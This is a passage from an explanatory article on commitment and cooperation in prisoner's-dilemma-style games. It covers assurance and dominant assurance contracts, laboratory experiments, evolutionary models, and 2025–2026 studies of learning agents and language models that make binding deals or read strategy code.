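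The guarantee helps only if something already rules out the most extreme terms. In the original prisoner's dilemma, it doesn't help, because one efficient outcome has Tanya cooperating while Cinque defects. That gives her 0, and she can always get 1 by defecting. In the contract race above, the lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is 1.5, so a clash would bring each player 1.5 instead of 1. But if the players could also demand contracts with *q* at two thirds, the guarantee would drop back to 1.

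A better fallback is safe for any fixed pair of demands, but it may change which demands people make, and it can encourage grabbing. Suppose a clash now gives each person 1.5. If Cinque grabs, Tanya gets 1.5 whether she grabs or waits. If he waits, she gets 4 by grabbing and 3 by waiting, so grabbing is now weakly dominant. If both grab, they get 1.5 each, less than the average of 2 they would get by choosing at random without the fallback.

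DiGiovanni and colleagues deal with this through assumptions about what each party believes. Roughly, Tanya must be certain that Cinque won't treat her more harshly because she is willing to renegotiate. The Center's agenda, which DiGiovanni wrote a year later, treats this as an open problem and sets out three risks for a party that agrees to a safe improvement:

- Others who agree to it may demand more.
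- Others who stay out may demand more.
- The parties may insist on different improvements.

One answer to the first risk is to require *participation independence*, meaning that Cinque's demand must be the same as it would have been if Tanya hadn't joined. This may not be strict enough. Cinque might settle on 60% because he expects Tanya to join, and demand it whether or not she does, even though he would have asked for 50% if he had known she wouldn't. A stricter condition, *foreknowledge independence*, rules this out. In the race above, if Cinque grabs because he is counting on the fallback, he could meet the first condition and fail the second. The Center hasn't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

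DiGiovanni also acknowledges that the main program in the earlier paper needs reworking, because it offers its fallback too freely and so invites exploitation. The results assume that players commit independently, which is a poor description of a race. They also assume that each party can verify how the other's program *would* have responded to different commitments, which is much harder than checking whether someone has signed. A later post, summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, adds that a party may stay out to signal aggression.

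*Surrogate goals* might need less checking. An agent gives its successor a new goal that nobody otherwise cares about, such as preventing anyone from creating a certain harmless object. It also makes the successor respond to threats against this goal as it would to threats against the original one. Someone who wants to threaten the successor can then target the new goal and get the same concessions. If the threat fails and the threatener carries it out, nothing of real value is lost.

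This arguably works only if the agent adopts the new goal before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, it could make high demands, knowing that it no longer has anything to lose. Early commitments could therefore rule out the remedy. The Center plans to test whether AI models recommend such irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives.

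## What changes when there are more than two parties?

An assurance contract between two parties is useful only if both sign. With more parties, the drafter has to decide how many signatures are enough, and that decision changes who has a reason to sign.

### A five-player dilemma

In a many-player prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. Suppose Tanya and four neighbours can each contribute to a shared project. Each contribution costs the contributor 10 and gives all five of them 4 each.

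| Number who contribute | Each contributor gets | Everyone else gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | – | 50 |

Tanya gets back only 4 of the 10 she spends, so contributing leaves her 6 worse off whatever her neighbours do. Without a contract, nobody contributes and everyone gets 0, although they could have had 10 each.

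### Requiring every signature

Suppose a contract obliges all five to contribute if all five sign, and otherwise has no effect. If the other four sign, Tanya gets 10 by signing and 0 by staying out. If any of them doesn't sign, she gets 0 either way. Signing is therefore weakly dominant, as it was in the two-player signing game. Nobody can free ride, because the contract has no effect unless everyone signs.

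The contract can fail in many more ways than it can with two parties. Whenever at least two people stay out, none of them can complete the contract by signing alone, so none has a reason to switch. In a group of five, there are 26 equilibria in which the contract fails and one in which everybody signs. For a group of 25, Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria, only one of which produces the public good.

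As before, even a small cost means that signing is no longer weakly dominant, and with five people the same cost is harder to justify. If signing costs 0.2 and each of the others signs independently with probability *q*, Tanya should sign only if 10*q*⁴ is more than 0.2, which requires *q* to be above 38%. In the two-player game, the same cost required only 10%. In a group of 25 with the same costs and benefits per contribution, *q* would have to be above about 78%, even though success would bring each person 90.

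A contract is also more likely to fail when it needs more signatures. If each person has a 5% chance of refusing, making a mistake or being away, a contract that needs five signatures fails 23% of the time, and one that needs 25 fails 72% of the time. A check that wrongly rejects 5% of honest signers has the same effect.

Requiring unanimity also gives everyone a veto. Once four people have signed, the fifth signature is worth a total of 40 to them, and the fifth person could demand nearly that much to sign. The group can prevent this by having everyone sign at the same time, on terms that nobody can alter.

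### When three signatures are enough

Now suppose the contract activates if at least three people sign, and binds only those who signed. If exactly three do, they get 2 each and the two outsiders get 12 each. No signer wants to withdraw, because the contract would lapse and they would get 0. Neither outsider wants to join, because they would get 6 instead of 12. This is therefore an equilibrium. There are ten such equilibria, one for each possible set of three signers, and each person prefers those in which they are an outsider.

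A lower threshold is useful when somebody really won't sign. If one of five neighbours objects to all contracts on principle, a contract that needs five signatures achieves nothing, while one that needs four gives the signers 6 each. But the objector then gets 16, so people who have no objection gain by pretending to have one. McEvoy observes in *Not It* that most voluntary coalitions of this kind don't require everyone to take part, which gives people an incentive to free ride.

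The lower threshold may not even make the contract more robust. Once two people have decided to free ride on a contract with a threshold of three, all three remaining signatures are essential. If each intended signer fails to sign with probability *e* and neither free rider steps in, the expected total is 30(1 − *e*)³, against 50(1 − *e*)⁵ for the unanimous contract. The unanimous contract does better if *e* is below about 23%. The lower threshold copes better with refusals if the free riders can see that a signature is missing and still have time to add theirs.

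### Would the others really walk away?

The unanimous contract depends on the threat that the other four will abandon the project if Tanya stays out. But they could draft a new contract without her and get 6 each. If she expects them to do that, she should stay out and collect 16.

The Coase theorem holds that people will reach an efficient outcome by voluntary agreement if enforcing agreements costs nothing. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) object that a voluntary agreement must also leave people free not to take part. So in their model, people first decide separately whether to participate, and then only the participants bargain.

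In the five-player example, three or more participants will agree to contribute, because each of them gains by it. Two won't, because each would lose 2. If Tanya participates, she gains 2 when exactly two others do, since the project would fail without her. She loses 6 when three or four others do, since it would have gone ahead anyway. If everyone participates with the same probability *q*, the gain and the loss balance when

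2 × 6*q*²(1 − *q*)² = 6 × [4*q*³(1 − *q*) + *q*⁴],

which gives a *q* of about 31%. At least three people then turn up only 18% of the time, and the average payoff is about 1.1 instead of 10.

A larger group makes this worse. With ten people and the same costs and benefits, each participates about 11% of the time, and the project goes ahead only 8% of the time. *The Possibility of Cooperation in an n-Person Prisoners' Dilemma with Institutional Arrangements* (Okada, 1993) found the same tendency in a model where people negotiate over creating an agency to enforce cooperation. Each person's probability of joining the negotiations falls towards zero as the group grows.

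Dixit and Olson found that their game can also have a fully efficient equilibrium, but even very small transaction costs can destroy it. They end by outlining a kind of coercion that would restore efficiency. Even without coercion, people may do somewhat better than Dixit and Olson predicted. In an experiment on the game, *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* found outcomes that were closer to full efficiency but still fell short of it.

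Okada's *Cooperation and Institution in Games* describes a later model in which participants vote. People first announce whether they will join an institution that compels its members to contribute, and the institution goes ahead only if every participant approves it. All five joining can be an equilibrium if everyone expects a group of four to vote the institution down, but those four would each give up 6 by doing so. Kosfeld and colleagues showed in 2009 that if each player must have a single best choice at every stage, only the smallest group that gains from cooperating will form, which in the example is a group of three.

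Running costs can raise the total payoff by increasing the number of members needed for the group to gain. Suppose the institution costs 6, shared among its members. Three members would only break even, so the smallest group that gains now has four. Each member gets 4.5 and the outsider gets 16, for a total of 34, compared with 30 when the institution was free.

The threat to walk away would be believable if the other four could bind themselves in advance to sign only the unanimous contract, and Tanya could verify this before deciding. An updateless policy of refusing smaller contracts would also work, if the check could detect it. The drawback of both is that one person who still refuses leaves everybody with nothing.

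Repeating the game offers a less drastic solution. Okada describes a 2012 result by Maruta and Okada for players who face the dilemma repeatedly, care enough about the future, and can enlarge their group each round but never leave it. Roughly, the group keeps growing until nobody outside has a reason to join. With the payoffs used here, any three outsiders gain by joining together, because each pays 10 and gets 12 from the three new contributions. The group therefore grows until at most two people are left out, so in a community of 100, at least 98 would end up contributing. This is far better than three contributors, but it depends heavily on the rule that members can't leave.

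### Paying people if the contract fails

Tabarrok's 1998 paper proposed a different remedy, the *dominant assurance contract*. An organiser promises to pay everyone who signs a bonus if the contract misses its threshold. The table shows what Tanya gets, depending on how many of the other four sign, when the bonus is 1:

| Tanya's choice | 0 others sign | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others | 4 others |
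|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold of five** | | | | | |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign, no bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Sign, bonus of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| **Threshold of three** | | | | | |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| Sign, no bonus | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Sign, bonus of 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

When the threshold is five, the bonus makes signing strictly better whatever the others do. "Nobody signs" is no longer an equilibrium, because anyone could gain 1 by signing alone. Everybody signs, so the organiser never pays the bonus. Tabarrok compares this to deposit insurance, which can avoid paying out by preventing a bank run.

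The bonus can be very small, but it has to exceed the cost of signing. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)*, a 2023 post by the LessWrong contributor moyamo, has ten villagers who each value a paved road at $15. Paving costs $90, and making a payment costs each villager another $1 in time and trouble. If all ten pay, each comes out $5 ahead. If the contract needs all ten signatures and someone refuses, each villager who signed loses $1, so any bonus above $1 would make signing worthwhile whether or not the contract succeeds.

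When the threshold is three, the bonus still eliminates the equilibrium in which nobody signs, but it doesn't stop free riding. If three others sign, Tanya gets 12 by staying out and 6 by signing. In every equilibrium where nobody chooses at random, exactly three people sign. Tabarrok proved that the number of signers in such equilibria equals the threshold for any threshold below the full group, provided signers gain when the contract succeeds.

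His popular account, Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), omits this complication. In its example, a donor pays $80 towards a project worth $100 to him. If the others donate too, he gains $20, and if they don't, he gets the bonus, so donating is a "win-win". That is true only if the project can't go ahead without him. If it can, he does better to keep his $80 and still get the $100 benefit.

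The organiser bears the risk that somebody will fail to sign, and may want to charge for it. Suppose she takes a fee of 1 from each signer if the five-signature contract activates and pays each signer a bonus of 1 if it doesn't. If each person fails to sign 5% of the time, she collects about 3.9 in fees on average and pays out about 0.9 in bonuses. She breaks even if each person fails to sign about 16% of the time. In Tabarrok's model, a lone organiser could charge almost the whole value of the good, but competition between organisers would push the price down towards cost.

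The signers also have to trust the organiser. Tabarrok assumes that a court will enforce the bonus, as it would a lottery prize. Without a court, the organiser could put the money in escrow before anyone signs, and the check would have to cover that deposit too.

### What a large group will pay

Tanya's neighbours know exactly what the project is worth to one another, which is rarely true of a large group. The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that no decentralised pricing system could determine the best level of public goods, because each person gains by understating how much they value those goods. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok presents refund bonuses as a challenge to this conclusion and reports that they have worked in laboratory experiments.

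How far the challenge succeeds depends on what the organiser knows. If everyone values the good at $1 or more, she can charge just under $1, require every signature and raise almost $1 per person. But if people's values are private and spread evenly between $0 and $1, a unanimous contract at any worthwhile price would almost certainly fail. The organiser then has to accept a lower threshold, which lets people free ride again.

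Jessica Taylor worked out how much such a contract can raise. Someone who signs makes the difference between success and failure only if the others are exactly one signature short. As Taylor (2023), in *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, explains, that possibility is what makes people's contributions depend on how much they value the good. The organiser does best by setting the threshold at about half the group, with terms that lead people to sign if they value the good at more than 50 cents. Ignoring the cost of producing the good, her expected profit is

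50 cents × the threshold × the probability that exactly that many people sign.

With 100 people, the threshold is 50 and the chance of hitting it exactly is about 8%, so she makes about $2. With 400 people, the threshold is 200 but the chance is only 4%, so she makes about $4. Her profit grows with the square root of the group's size, so quadrupling the group only doubles it. With 10,000 people, she would make about $20 from a good worth $5,000 to the group.

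Tabarrok wrote that the profit grows in proportion to the size of the group. Taylor thought this was a mathematical error, and it does look like one, because Tabarrok's formula makes the profit grow with the square root of the group's size. Taylor later found a matching impossibility result in the economics literature.

One reader, who had independently reached the same rule, commented that little revenue is available once a group is much larger than 100, and that "you still need a benefactor". Taylor suggested that advanced AI might do better, because it could predict more accurately what others value and because AI agents could make their code public. Either would help only by giving the organiser some of the knowledge she has in the five-player example.

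### Small public trials

In January 2023, the writer Arjun Panickssery offered to review Steven Pinker's book *The Sense of Style* if at least ten people sent $20 each. If fewer did, everyone who had paid would get $25 back. Nine people paid, most of them after Marginal Revolution publicised the offer. They made $5 each, and Panickssery lost $45.

Panickssery thought this was close to success, because in theory there is an equilibrium in which exactly ten people pay. But that equilibrium requires the review to be worth at least $20 to each of them. If it is worth less than that to everyone, the equilibrium in Tabarrok's theory is one signer short of the threshold. Nine people collect the bonus, and nobody else signs because the tenth signer would have to buy the review. The result fits an overpriced contract at least as well as a near miss. One trial isn't enough to distinguish between them,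 particularly as Panickssery suspected that some people had paid for the novelty or as a bet that the offer would fail.

Panickssery acknowledged that a book review is also a strange thing to fund this way, because a writer can send it only to those who paid. In *Dominant Assurance Contract Experiment #2*, Panickssery moved on to weekly community dinners at a house in Berkeley that July. This contract set its threshold in money, at $700, with a minimum payment of $20. Thirty-five people paying the minimum would reach it, but so could fewer people paying more, which makes any one person's absence less damaging.

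That November, moyamo launched EnsureDone, a platform for dominant assurance contracts. *Update #2 to "Dominant Assurance Contract Platform"* announced three projects and promised backers the public good if a project succeeded and a refund plus a bonus if it didn't.

### Why are these contracts rare?

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who also described commitment races, asked on LessWrong, *Why aren't assurance contracts widely used?* One commenter answered that the versions without a bonus are becoming common. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter uses them, and the commenter's neighbours were using one to raise money for a synagogue.

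A contributor called hiblick blamed the lack of bonuses on organisers' incentives. Organisers choose the type of contract, and they pay no bonuses if an ordinary one fails. This explains why an organiser with a doubtful project would avoid offering bonuses, but one who is confident of success risks little by offering them. *Signaling Quality* argues that bonuses can therefore help investors recognise strong projects, and reports an experiment that supports this. If so, hiblick's explanation works best where investors don't yet see a missing bonus as a bad sign.

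Bonuses may also attract people who want the contract to fail. A comment on *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem* warned that some people will pledge only in the hope of a bonus, resent having to pay if the contract succeeds, and perhaps try to sabotage it. A large bonus could make even people who want the project prefer failure. In the five-player example with a threshold of three, success brings each of the three signers 2, so they would gain more from failure if the bonus were 3. None of them could gain by withdrawing, because they would forfeit the bonus, but each would have a reason to discourage the others.

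Kickstarter's popularity is weaker evidence for assurance contracts than it seems, because its backers often receive a product that non-backers have to buy. Tabarrok showed that when an organiser can exclude those who don't pay, signing a contract with a bonus is a dominant strategy at any threshold. Tanya's neighbours can't exclude anyone from the benefits of their project, so a threshold below unanimity lets people free ride.

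## Do people and simulated populations cooperate more when commitments come first?

An enforced contract turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which signing is weakly dominant. But people may not see this, or may decline to sign because they expect others to decline. Economists have tested several such contracts in laboratory experiments that enforce whatever the players agree to.

### A veto on the result

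In *Approval Mechanism to Solve Prisoner's Dilemma*, Saijo, Masuda and Yamakawa (2017) gave players a veto. Both players first choose whether to cooperate. Each then sees the other's choice and approves or rejects it. If both approve, their choices stand; otherwise, both get the payoff for mutual defection.

With these payoffs, a player who has cooperated with a defector should reject, which raises the payoff from 0 to 1. After mutual cooperation, approving brings 3 if the other player also approves, while rejecting brings only 1. Players who work this out can expect 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each otherwise, the same payoffs as in the game where Tanya and Cinque sign or stay out, with cooperating in place of signing. But the veto depends on what the other player has done, so it works only for actions that somebody can still undo, which rules out a confession that the prosecutor has already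 used.

In the experiment at Osaka University, players got 14 each if both cooperated and 10 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 17 and the cooperator got 7. Sixty people played with the veto and twenty without it. Each played 19 rounds, never with the same partner twice. The cooperation rate was 93.2% with the veto and 7.9% without it. Without the veto, none of the 190 pairings ended in mutual cooperation.

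People didn't need practice to use the veto. The cooperation rate was 90% in the first round, and Saijo and colleagues got similar results when people played only once. Both players defected in 1 of the 570 pairings with a veto. In 32 others, one player defected and the cooperator vetoed the result. Universal refusal, which Tabarrok saw as a serious weakness of assurance contracts, seems to be a minor one when there are only two parties and signing costs nothing.

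Masuda, Okano and Saijo adapted the veto to a public good, and contributions averaged 94.9%. Saijo and colleagues caution that for such results to extend further, the parties have to accept the veto first, and somebody may have to enforce the agreement. The parties also have to know what counts as cooperation. Saijo and colleagues point out that countries had negotiated over climate change for more than 20 years without settling what each of them should do.

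### Paying the other player to cooperate

In 1994, the economist Hal Varian proposed that before the game, each player make a binding offer to pay the other for cooperating. Suppose Tanya offers Cinque 2.5. Cooperating then earns him 5.5 instead of 5 if she cooperates, and 2.5 instead of 1 if she defects, so he cooperates whatever she does. If he makes her the same offer, she cooperates too, the payments cancel out, and each gets 3.

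Both want to offer as little as possible. The smallest offer that can work is 2, which exactly cancels the gain from defecting against a cooperator.

*Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Andreoni and Varian, 1999) tested the idea on a slightly asymmetric dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid one player 6 and the other 7, and mutual defection paid them 3 and 4. A player who defected against a cooperator got 9 or 11, and the cooperator got nothing. Randomly matched pairs played 15 rounds without offers and then 25 rounds with them. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) reports that cooperation rose from 26% to 50%. The same people played both parts, so practice could have affected the result, but it would probably have lowered cooperation. It did so in the plain dilemma in Osaka, where the rate fell from 11% in the first five rounds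 to 6% in the last five.

Charness and colleagues tested this with 144 people, who each played 25 rounds of one of three asymmetric dilemmas. In one of these, mutual cooperation paid 40 and 52, mutual defection paid 28 and 24, and a player who defected against a cooperator got 52 or 60 while the cooperator got 8. Across the three games, people cooperated 43–68% of the time when they could make offers and 11–18% when they couldn't. The groups without offers rarely cooperated even though they too met the same three people repeatedly, which might have encouraged cooperation by itself.

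Offers raised cooperation in both experiments, but by less than the veto did in Osaka. Saijo and colleagues compared the two directly by having another sixty people play the Osaka dilemma with offers. The cooperation rate was 75.2%, about 18 percentage points lower than with the veto. The researchers suspect that players find it hard to think ahead because there are so many possible offers, whereas a player with a veto has only four situations to consider.

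The size of the offer also caused trouble. In Osaka, defecting always brought 3 more than cooperating, so an offer of 3 left the other player indifferent between the two. In 83 pairings, one player was offered exactly 3 and defected, while the other was offered 4 and cooperated. Hamaguchi, Mitani and Saijo (2003), in *Does the Varian Mechanism Work?*, had already found that people trading emissions permits under Varian's scheme didn't behave as the theory predicts. In an assurance contract, players answer yes or no, so in this respect it is more like the veto.

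### Letting people name their own threshold

When a contract has more than two parties, someone has to set the number of signatures it needs. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, let each participant choose their own number. In groups of five, each person had 10 points to keep or put into a project, and each contribution gave everyone 6 points. Contributing therefore left a person 4 points worse off, but each person got 30 points if everybody contributed and only 10 if nobody did.

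Each person told a computer how many others would have to contribute before they would. They could also commit to contributing whatever the others did, or to not contributing at all. The computer then found the largest group whose conditions were all met, much as the evaluator did with the pledges of Tanya, Cinque and Rosa.

People can raise a group's contributions this way without taking a risk. Suppose three members contribute and two refuse. The contributors get 18 each and the refusers get 28. Either refuser can safely switch to the message "I'll contribute only if all four others do", because they then contribute only if everybody does, and in that case they get 30. Once both have switched, everybody contributes. But if only one person refuses, that person gets 34 and has no reason to switch. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public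 good provision in dynamic settings*, prove that if people adjust their messages over time and keep to safe ones like this, a group can settle only on outcomes where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In this example, that means four or five contributors.

Reischmann's experiment had 195 participants, who stayed in the same group for 20 rounds. Some groups used conditional offers, and in the others people chose whether to contribute without making offers. Contributions started at similar levels in both kinds of group but fell only in the groups without offers. In the last ten rounds, the contribution rate was 93% with conditional offers and 60% without them. In the last four rounds, every group that used offers had at least four contributors.

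In other sessions, each person had a one-in-five chance of getting nothing from the project, and nobody knew who these people were. Among those who did benefit, 81% contributed in the last ten rounds with conditional offers and 53% without. In several of the groups with offers, someone tried to free ride just before the end, so the others' conditions failed and all the contributions stopped at once.

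Even without offers, surprisingly many people contributed in the first round. Reischmann thinks the small groups and the all-or-nothing choice probably explain this. Playing with the same people for 20 rounds may also have kept later contributions up. The advantage of conditional offers is therefore easier to trust than the level of cooperation, which could be lower among strangers who meet once.

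### When nothing enforces the deal

Because nobody in these experiments could sign and then defect, the results show that people will accept an enforced contract, but not that they would keep one they were free to break. To test updateless choice, experimenters would have to read each participant's policy before play, activate the contract only for those whose policy was to keep it, and then let them choose freely. Nobody can read a student's policy that well, and in Charness's Barcelona experiment, where people had only each other's word, few of those who said they would cooperate did.

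In *Explicit versus Implicit Contracts for Dividing the Benefits of Cooperation*, Casari and Cason (2012) compared promises and contracts in a single setting. Two partners must both work hard to produce a surplus, and the stronger partner then divides it. When the stronger partner could promise a bonus without being bound to pay it, both worked hard about twice as often. Stronger partners usually promised to split the gains equally, but they paid that bonus only about a quarter of the time. With an enforceable contract, the best outcome was more than three times as common as with no offer.

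The promises helped the partners coordinate their effort. This is easier to understand in a partnership than in a prisoner's dilemma, because a weaker partner who hopes for some of the surplus may have a reason to work.

### Populations that copy success

People in a laboratory can think about a contract before they accept it, but individuals in evolutionary models just follow a fixed strategy. They play single games against random partners and sometimes switch to the strategy of someone who is doing better. In *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation* (Han, Pereira and Santos, 2012), the chance of copying someone who earns *x* more is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−β*x*</sup>). The chance is one half when earnings are equal, and a higher β makes copying depend more strongly on the difference in earnings. Individuals also occasionally switch at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

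Some individuals in this model propose a deal before the game. They pay to arrange it, and anyone who accepts and then defects must pay them compensation. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, studied five strategies:

- *Proposers* offer a deal, cooperate if the partner accepts, and don't play if the partner refuses.
- *Cooperators* accept any deal and always cooperate.
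- *Defectors* refuse every deal and always defect.
- *Fake committers* accept deals and then defect.
- *Free riders* accept deals and honour them, but never pay to arrange one. If nobody offers them a deal, they defect.

The table shows what the individual on the left gets from each partner, with the payoffs used here, when a deal costs 0.2 to arrange and the compensation is 2.5. After a refusal, both get 1, as they do when a contract lapses. Han and colleagues give them 0 instead, but the conditions below are the same either way. When two proposers meet, one of them pays to arrange the deal, so each pays 0.1 on average.

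| | Proposer | Cooperator | Defector | Fake committer | Free rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| **Cooperator** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defector** | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Fake committer** | 2.5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Free rider** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Han and colleagues compare strategies two at a time to see which earns more when each makes up half of the population. Let *k* be the cost of arranging a deal. In a population of proposers and free riders, proposers average 3 − 3*k*/4. Free riders get 3 from proposers and 1 from each other, which averages 2. Proposers therefore earn more if *k* is below 4/3.

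In a population of proposers and fake committers, proposers average 1.5 + *d*/2 − 3*k*/4 and fake committers average 3 − *d*/2, where *d* is the compensation and *k* is the cost of a deal. Proposers do better if *d* is above 1.5 + 3*k*/4, which is 1.65 when a deal costs 0.2. More generally, if cooperating costs *c* and gives the partner *b*, a deal must cost less than 2(*b* − *c*)/3, and the compensation must be above *c* + 3*k*/4.

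Once the compensation is high enough, raising it further has little effect, so the cost of arranging deals matters more. But meeting these conditions doesn't fully protect proposers. With compensation of 1.65, a single fake committer among proposers would get 3.35, more than the 2.9 proposers get from one another. To deter the faker, the compensation must exceed 2.1, which is close to the fine of more than 2 that would make Tanya keep an ordinary contract.

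Free riders are harder to remove, because a single free rider gets 3 among proposers who get 2.9. With these payoffs, free riders do better than proposers until they make up about 5% of a large population. They do little harm at that level, since they honour every deal they are offered.

Cooperators cause more trouble. They also avoid the cost of arranging deals, so they can slowly replace proposers. Once cooperators are common, anyone who defects against them gets 5, and defection spreads until proposers return. Han, Pereira and Santos modelled this cycle in a population of 100 with no free riders, a deal cost of 0.05 and compensation of 4. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 and mutual defection gave 0. They calculated that the population would consist of proposers 77% of the time and of defectors 19% of the time.

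### Who pays for the deal?

Proposers can also refuse to make a deal with partners who won't share its cost. A free rider must then pay half or go without a deal. On the payoffs used here, this raises the limit on the cost of a deal from 4/3 to 4, the total that two players gain by cooperating instead of defecting. The compensation then needs to exceed only 1.5 + *k*/4.

*When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* distinguishes a cost that proposers pay only if the partner accepts from one they pay in advance. A proposer who pays in advance loses *k* on every defector. If proposers also bear the cost alone, they do better than defectors only if *k* is below 4/3, instead of below 4. Free riders already require *k* to be below 4/3, so paying in advance doesn't make the overall requirement stricter.

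Without a prior agreement, individuals can still pay to punish defectors after play. Han and colleagues found that when a deal and a punishment each cost about 0.05 to arrange, punishers had to inflict a loss of about 14 to achieve as much cooperation as people proposing deals did with far lower compensation. Punishment worked better when the cost was high, because free riders then outcompeted the proposers. Sharing the cost largely solves that problem.

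Someone must also collect the compensation. If fake committers pay only half the time, the amount has to double, from 1.65 to 3.3 in the example above. Without compensation, a fake committer gets 5 from a proposer, and the proposer's own payoff is negative. Proposers keep their word only because the model fixes that as their strategy. The simulations therefore show which kinds of deal survive when players copy successful strategies, but they don't test whether an updateless agent would keep a deal that nobody enforced.

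### Reputation instead of compensation

Krellner and Han (2025) replace compensation with reputation in *Words are not Wind*, first posted in 2023. Before each game, both players say whether they are willing to commit to cooperating. If both are, they make a public *joint commitment*, and each gives up some payoff to make it. If only one is willing, neither is committed, just as an assurance contract has no effect with only one signature.

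Everybody watches the games, but forms an opinion of the players only when those players had committed. In those games, cooperating earns a player a good opinion and defecting earns a bad one.

This rule avoids a problem in earlier models of reputation. Suppose Tanya defects against Cinque because she thinks he is a cheat. If Rosa thinks he is honest, she will think worse of Tanya, and their disagreement may spread to other people. Under the new rule, Tanya can refuse to commit to Cinque, so Rosa has nothing to judge.

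Each of the model's nine strategies combines a rule for committing (never, always, or only to partners the player trusts) with a rule for cooperating (never, always, or only under a commitment). Cooperating reduces a player's own payoff by 1 and gives the partner a benefit *b*. The simulations start with 100 players who never commit and never cooperate.

In almost all cases where *b* − 1 was greater than the cost of committing, cooperation rates rose above 70% when observers misread 1% of actions, and were close to 90% with no mistakes. The most successful strategy in most of these cases was to commit only to trusted partners and to cooperate only under a commitment.

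It succeeds because observers soon recognise players who make commitments and break them. When 1% of observations are wrong, only about 1% of observers trust a player who always breaks commitments, while about 99% trust one who keeps them. Two careful, honest players therefore reach a commitment about 98% of the time. This falls to about 90% when 5% of observations are wrong.

Because of these missed deals, trusting players, who commit to everybody, get slightly higher payoffs than careful ones while most players are honest. But fakes can exploit the trusting players, so fakes become more common too. Cooperation also falls somewhat when the benefit is very large compared with the cost of committing, because trusting players and fakes are then more common. Krellner and Han suggest that people might gain by spending extra on a commitment, such as an extravagant wedding. Players in the model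 couldn't choose how much to spend, so the simulations don't test this.

The assumptions about observers are demanding. Everyone sees every game, and although they may misread what a player did, they always know whether the pair had committed. Krellner and Han didn't test what happens when some people miss a game or are wrong about the commitment. The system also depends on players needing other partners later. Each pair may meet only once, but a player who cheats one partner loses the trust of the next. If Tanya and Cinque will never deal with anyone who hears about their game, a bad reputation won't hurt them.

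## Do AI agents cooperate when they can bind themselves or read each other's programs?

Individuals in evolutionary models can only copy strategies that researchers wrote for them, while learning agents find their own by trial and error. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can reason about a game in words or write a program to play it. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave such agents ways to commit themselves in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games.

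### Agents that learn to make deals

Zhu and colleagues trained agents on their proposal game, in which the players' proposals bind only if everyone accepts them. The software that runs the game then carries out the accepted proposals, so nobody can back out.

Each agent learns rules for what to propose, whether to accept the plan, and what to do if there is no deal. Over many games, it adjusts these rules to raise its own payoff. The agents also take account of how a change in their own proposal would affect the other's willingness to accept, whereas many learning methods treat the other players as a fixed part of the environment. In one version they can see each other's rules during training, and in another they have to estimate them.

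In the experiment's prisoner's dilemma, each player got −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got −3. Both versions learned to propose cooperation and accept it almost every time, and to defect without a deal, rather than getting stuck with everyone refusing deals. The agents that had to estimate each other's rules wavered more while learning.

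Agents that learned independently, with no way to make a deal, soon settled on mutual defection, as did agents that could offer each other payments. Agents with a mediator came second if the mediator only maximised the combined payoff. If the mediator also had to make it worthwhile for each agent to follow it, the agents settled on neither cooperation nor defection. Zhu and colleagues attribute the mediator's trouble partly to training, because its agents learned as if their partners never changed. The comparison therefore reflects the learning methods as much as the payments and mediators.

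The trained agents accepted any plan in which the other player cooperated, even if it let the agents themselves defect. They rejected plans in which the other player defected. A partner who always proposes defection therefore gains nothing from them, but one who proposes cooperation and accepts any plan could end up with −3.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a public goods game with groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents. Agreement rates stayed above 99%, although unanimous contracts should be harder to reach as groups grow. The agents' training helped somewhat by penalising proposals that would leave anyone worse off than with no deal.

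In another game, one player could gain 2 only if the other lost 1, so no single-round deal could benefit both. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which earns each an average of 0.5 per round instead of 0.

### Can language models read strategic code?

A player in a program game has to work out what the other program will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models do this, using 239 programs from a library of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner who always cooperated.

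The best model, o4-mini, classified programs correctly 88% of the time when their comments and class names were missing, and 84% when nearly every name in the code was a meaningless string, so it evidently didn't depend on recognising famous strategies by name. All the models were less accurate on programs that make random choices.

On this test, the best models scored above the roughly 71% accuracy at which cooperating with a predictor becomes worthwhile. But nobody wrote the library's programs to fool a reader, and a cheat would look for code that the model misreads.

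### Cooperative, selfish and deceptive programmers

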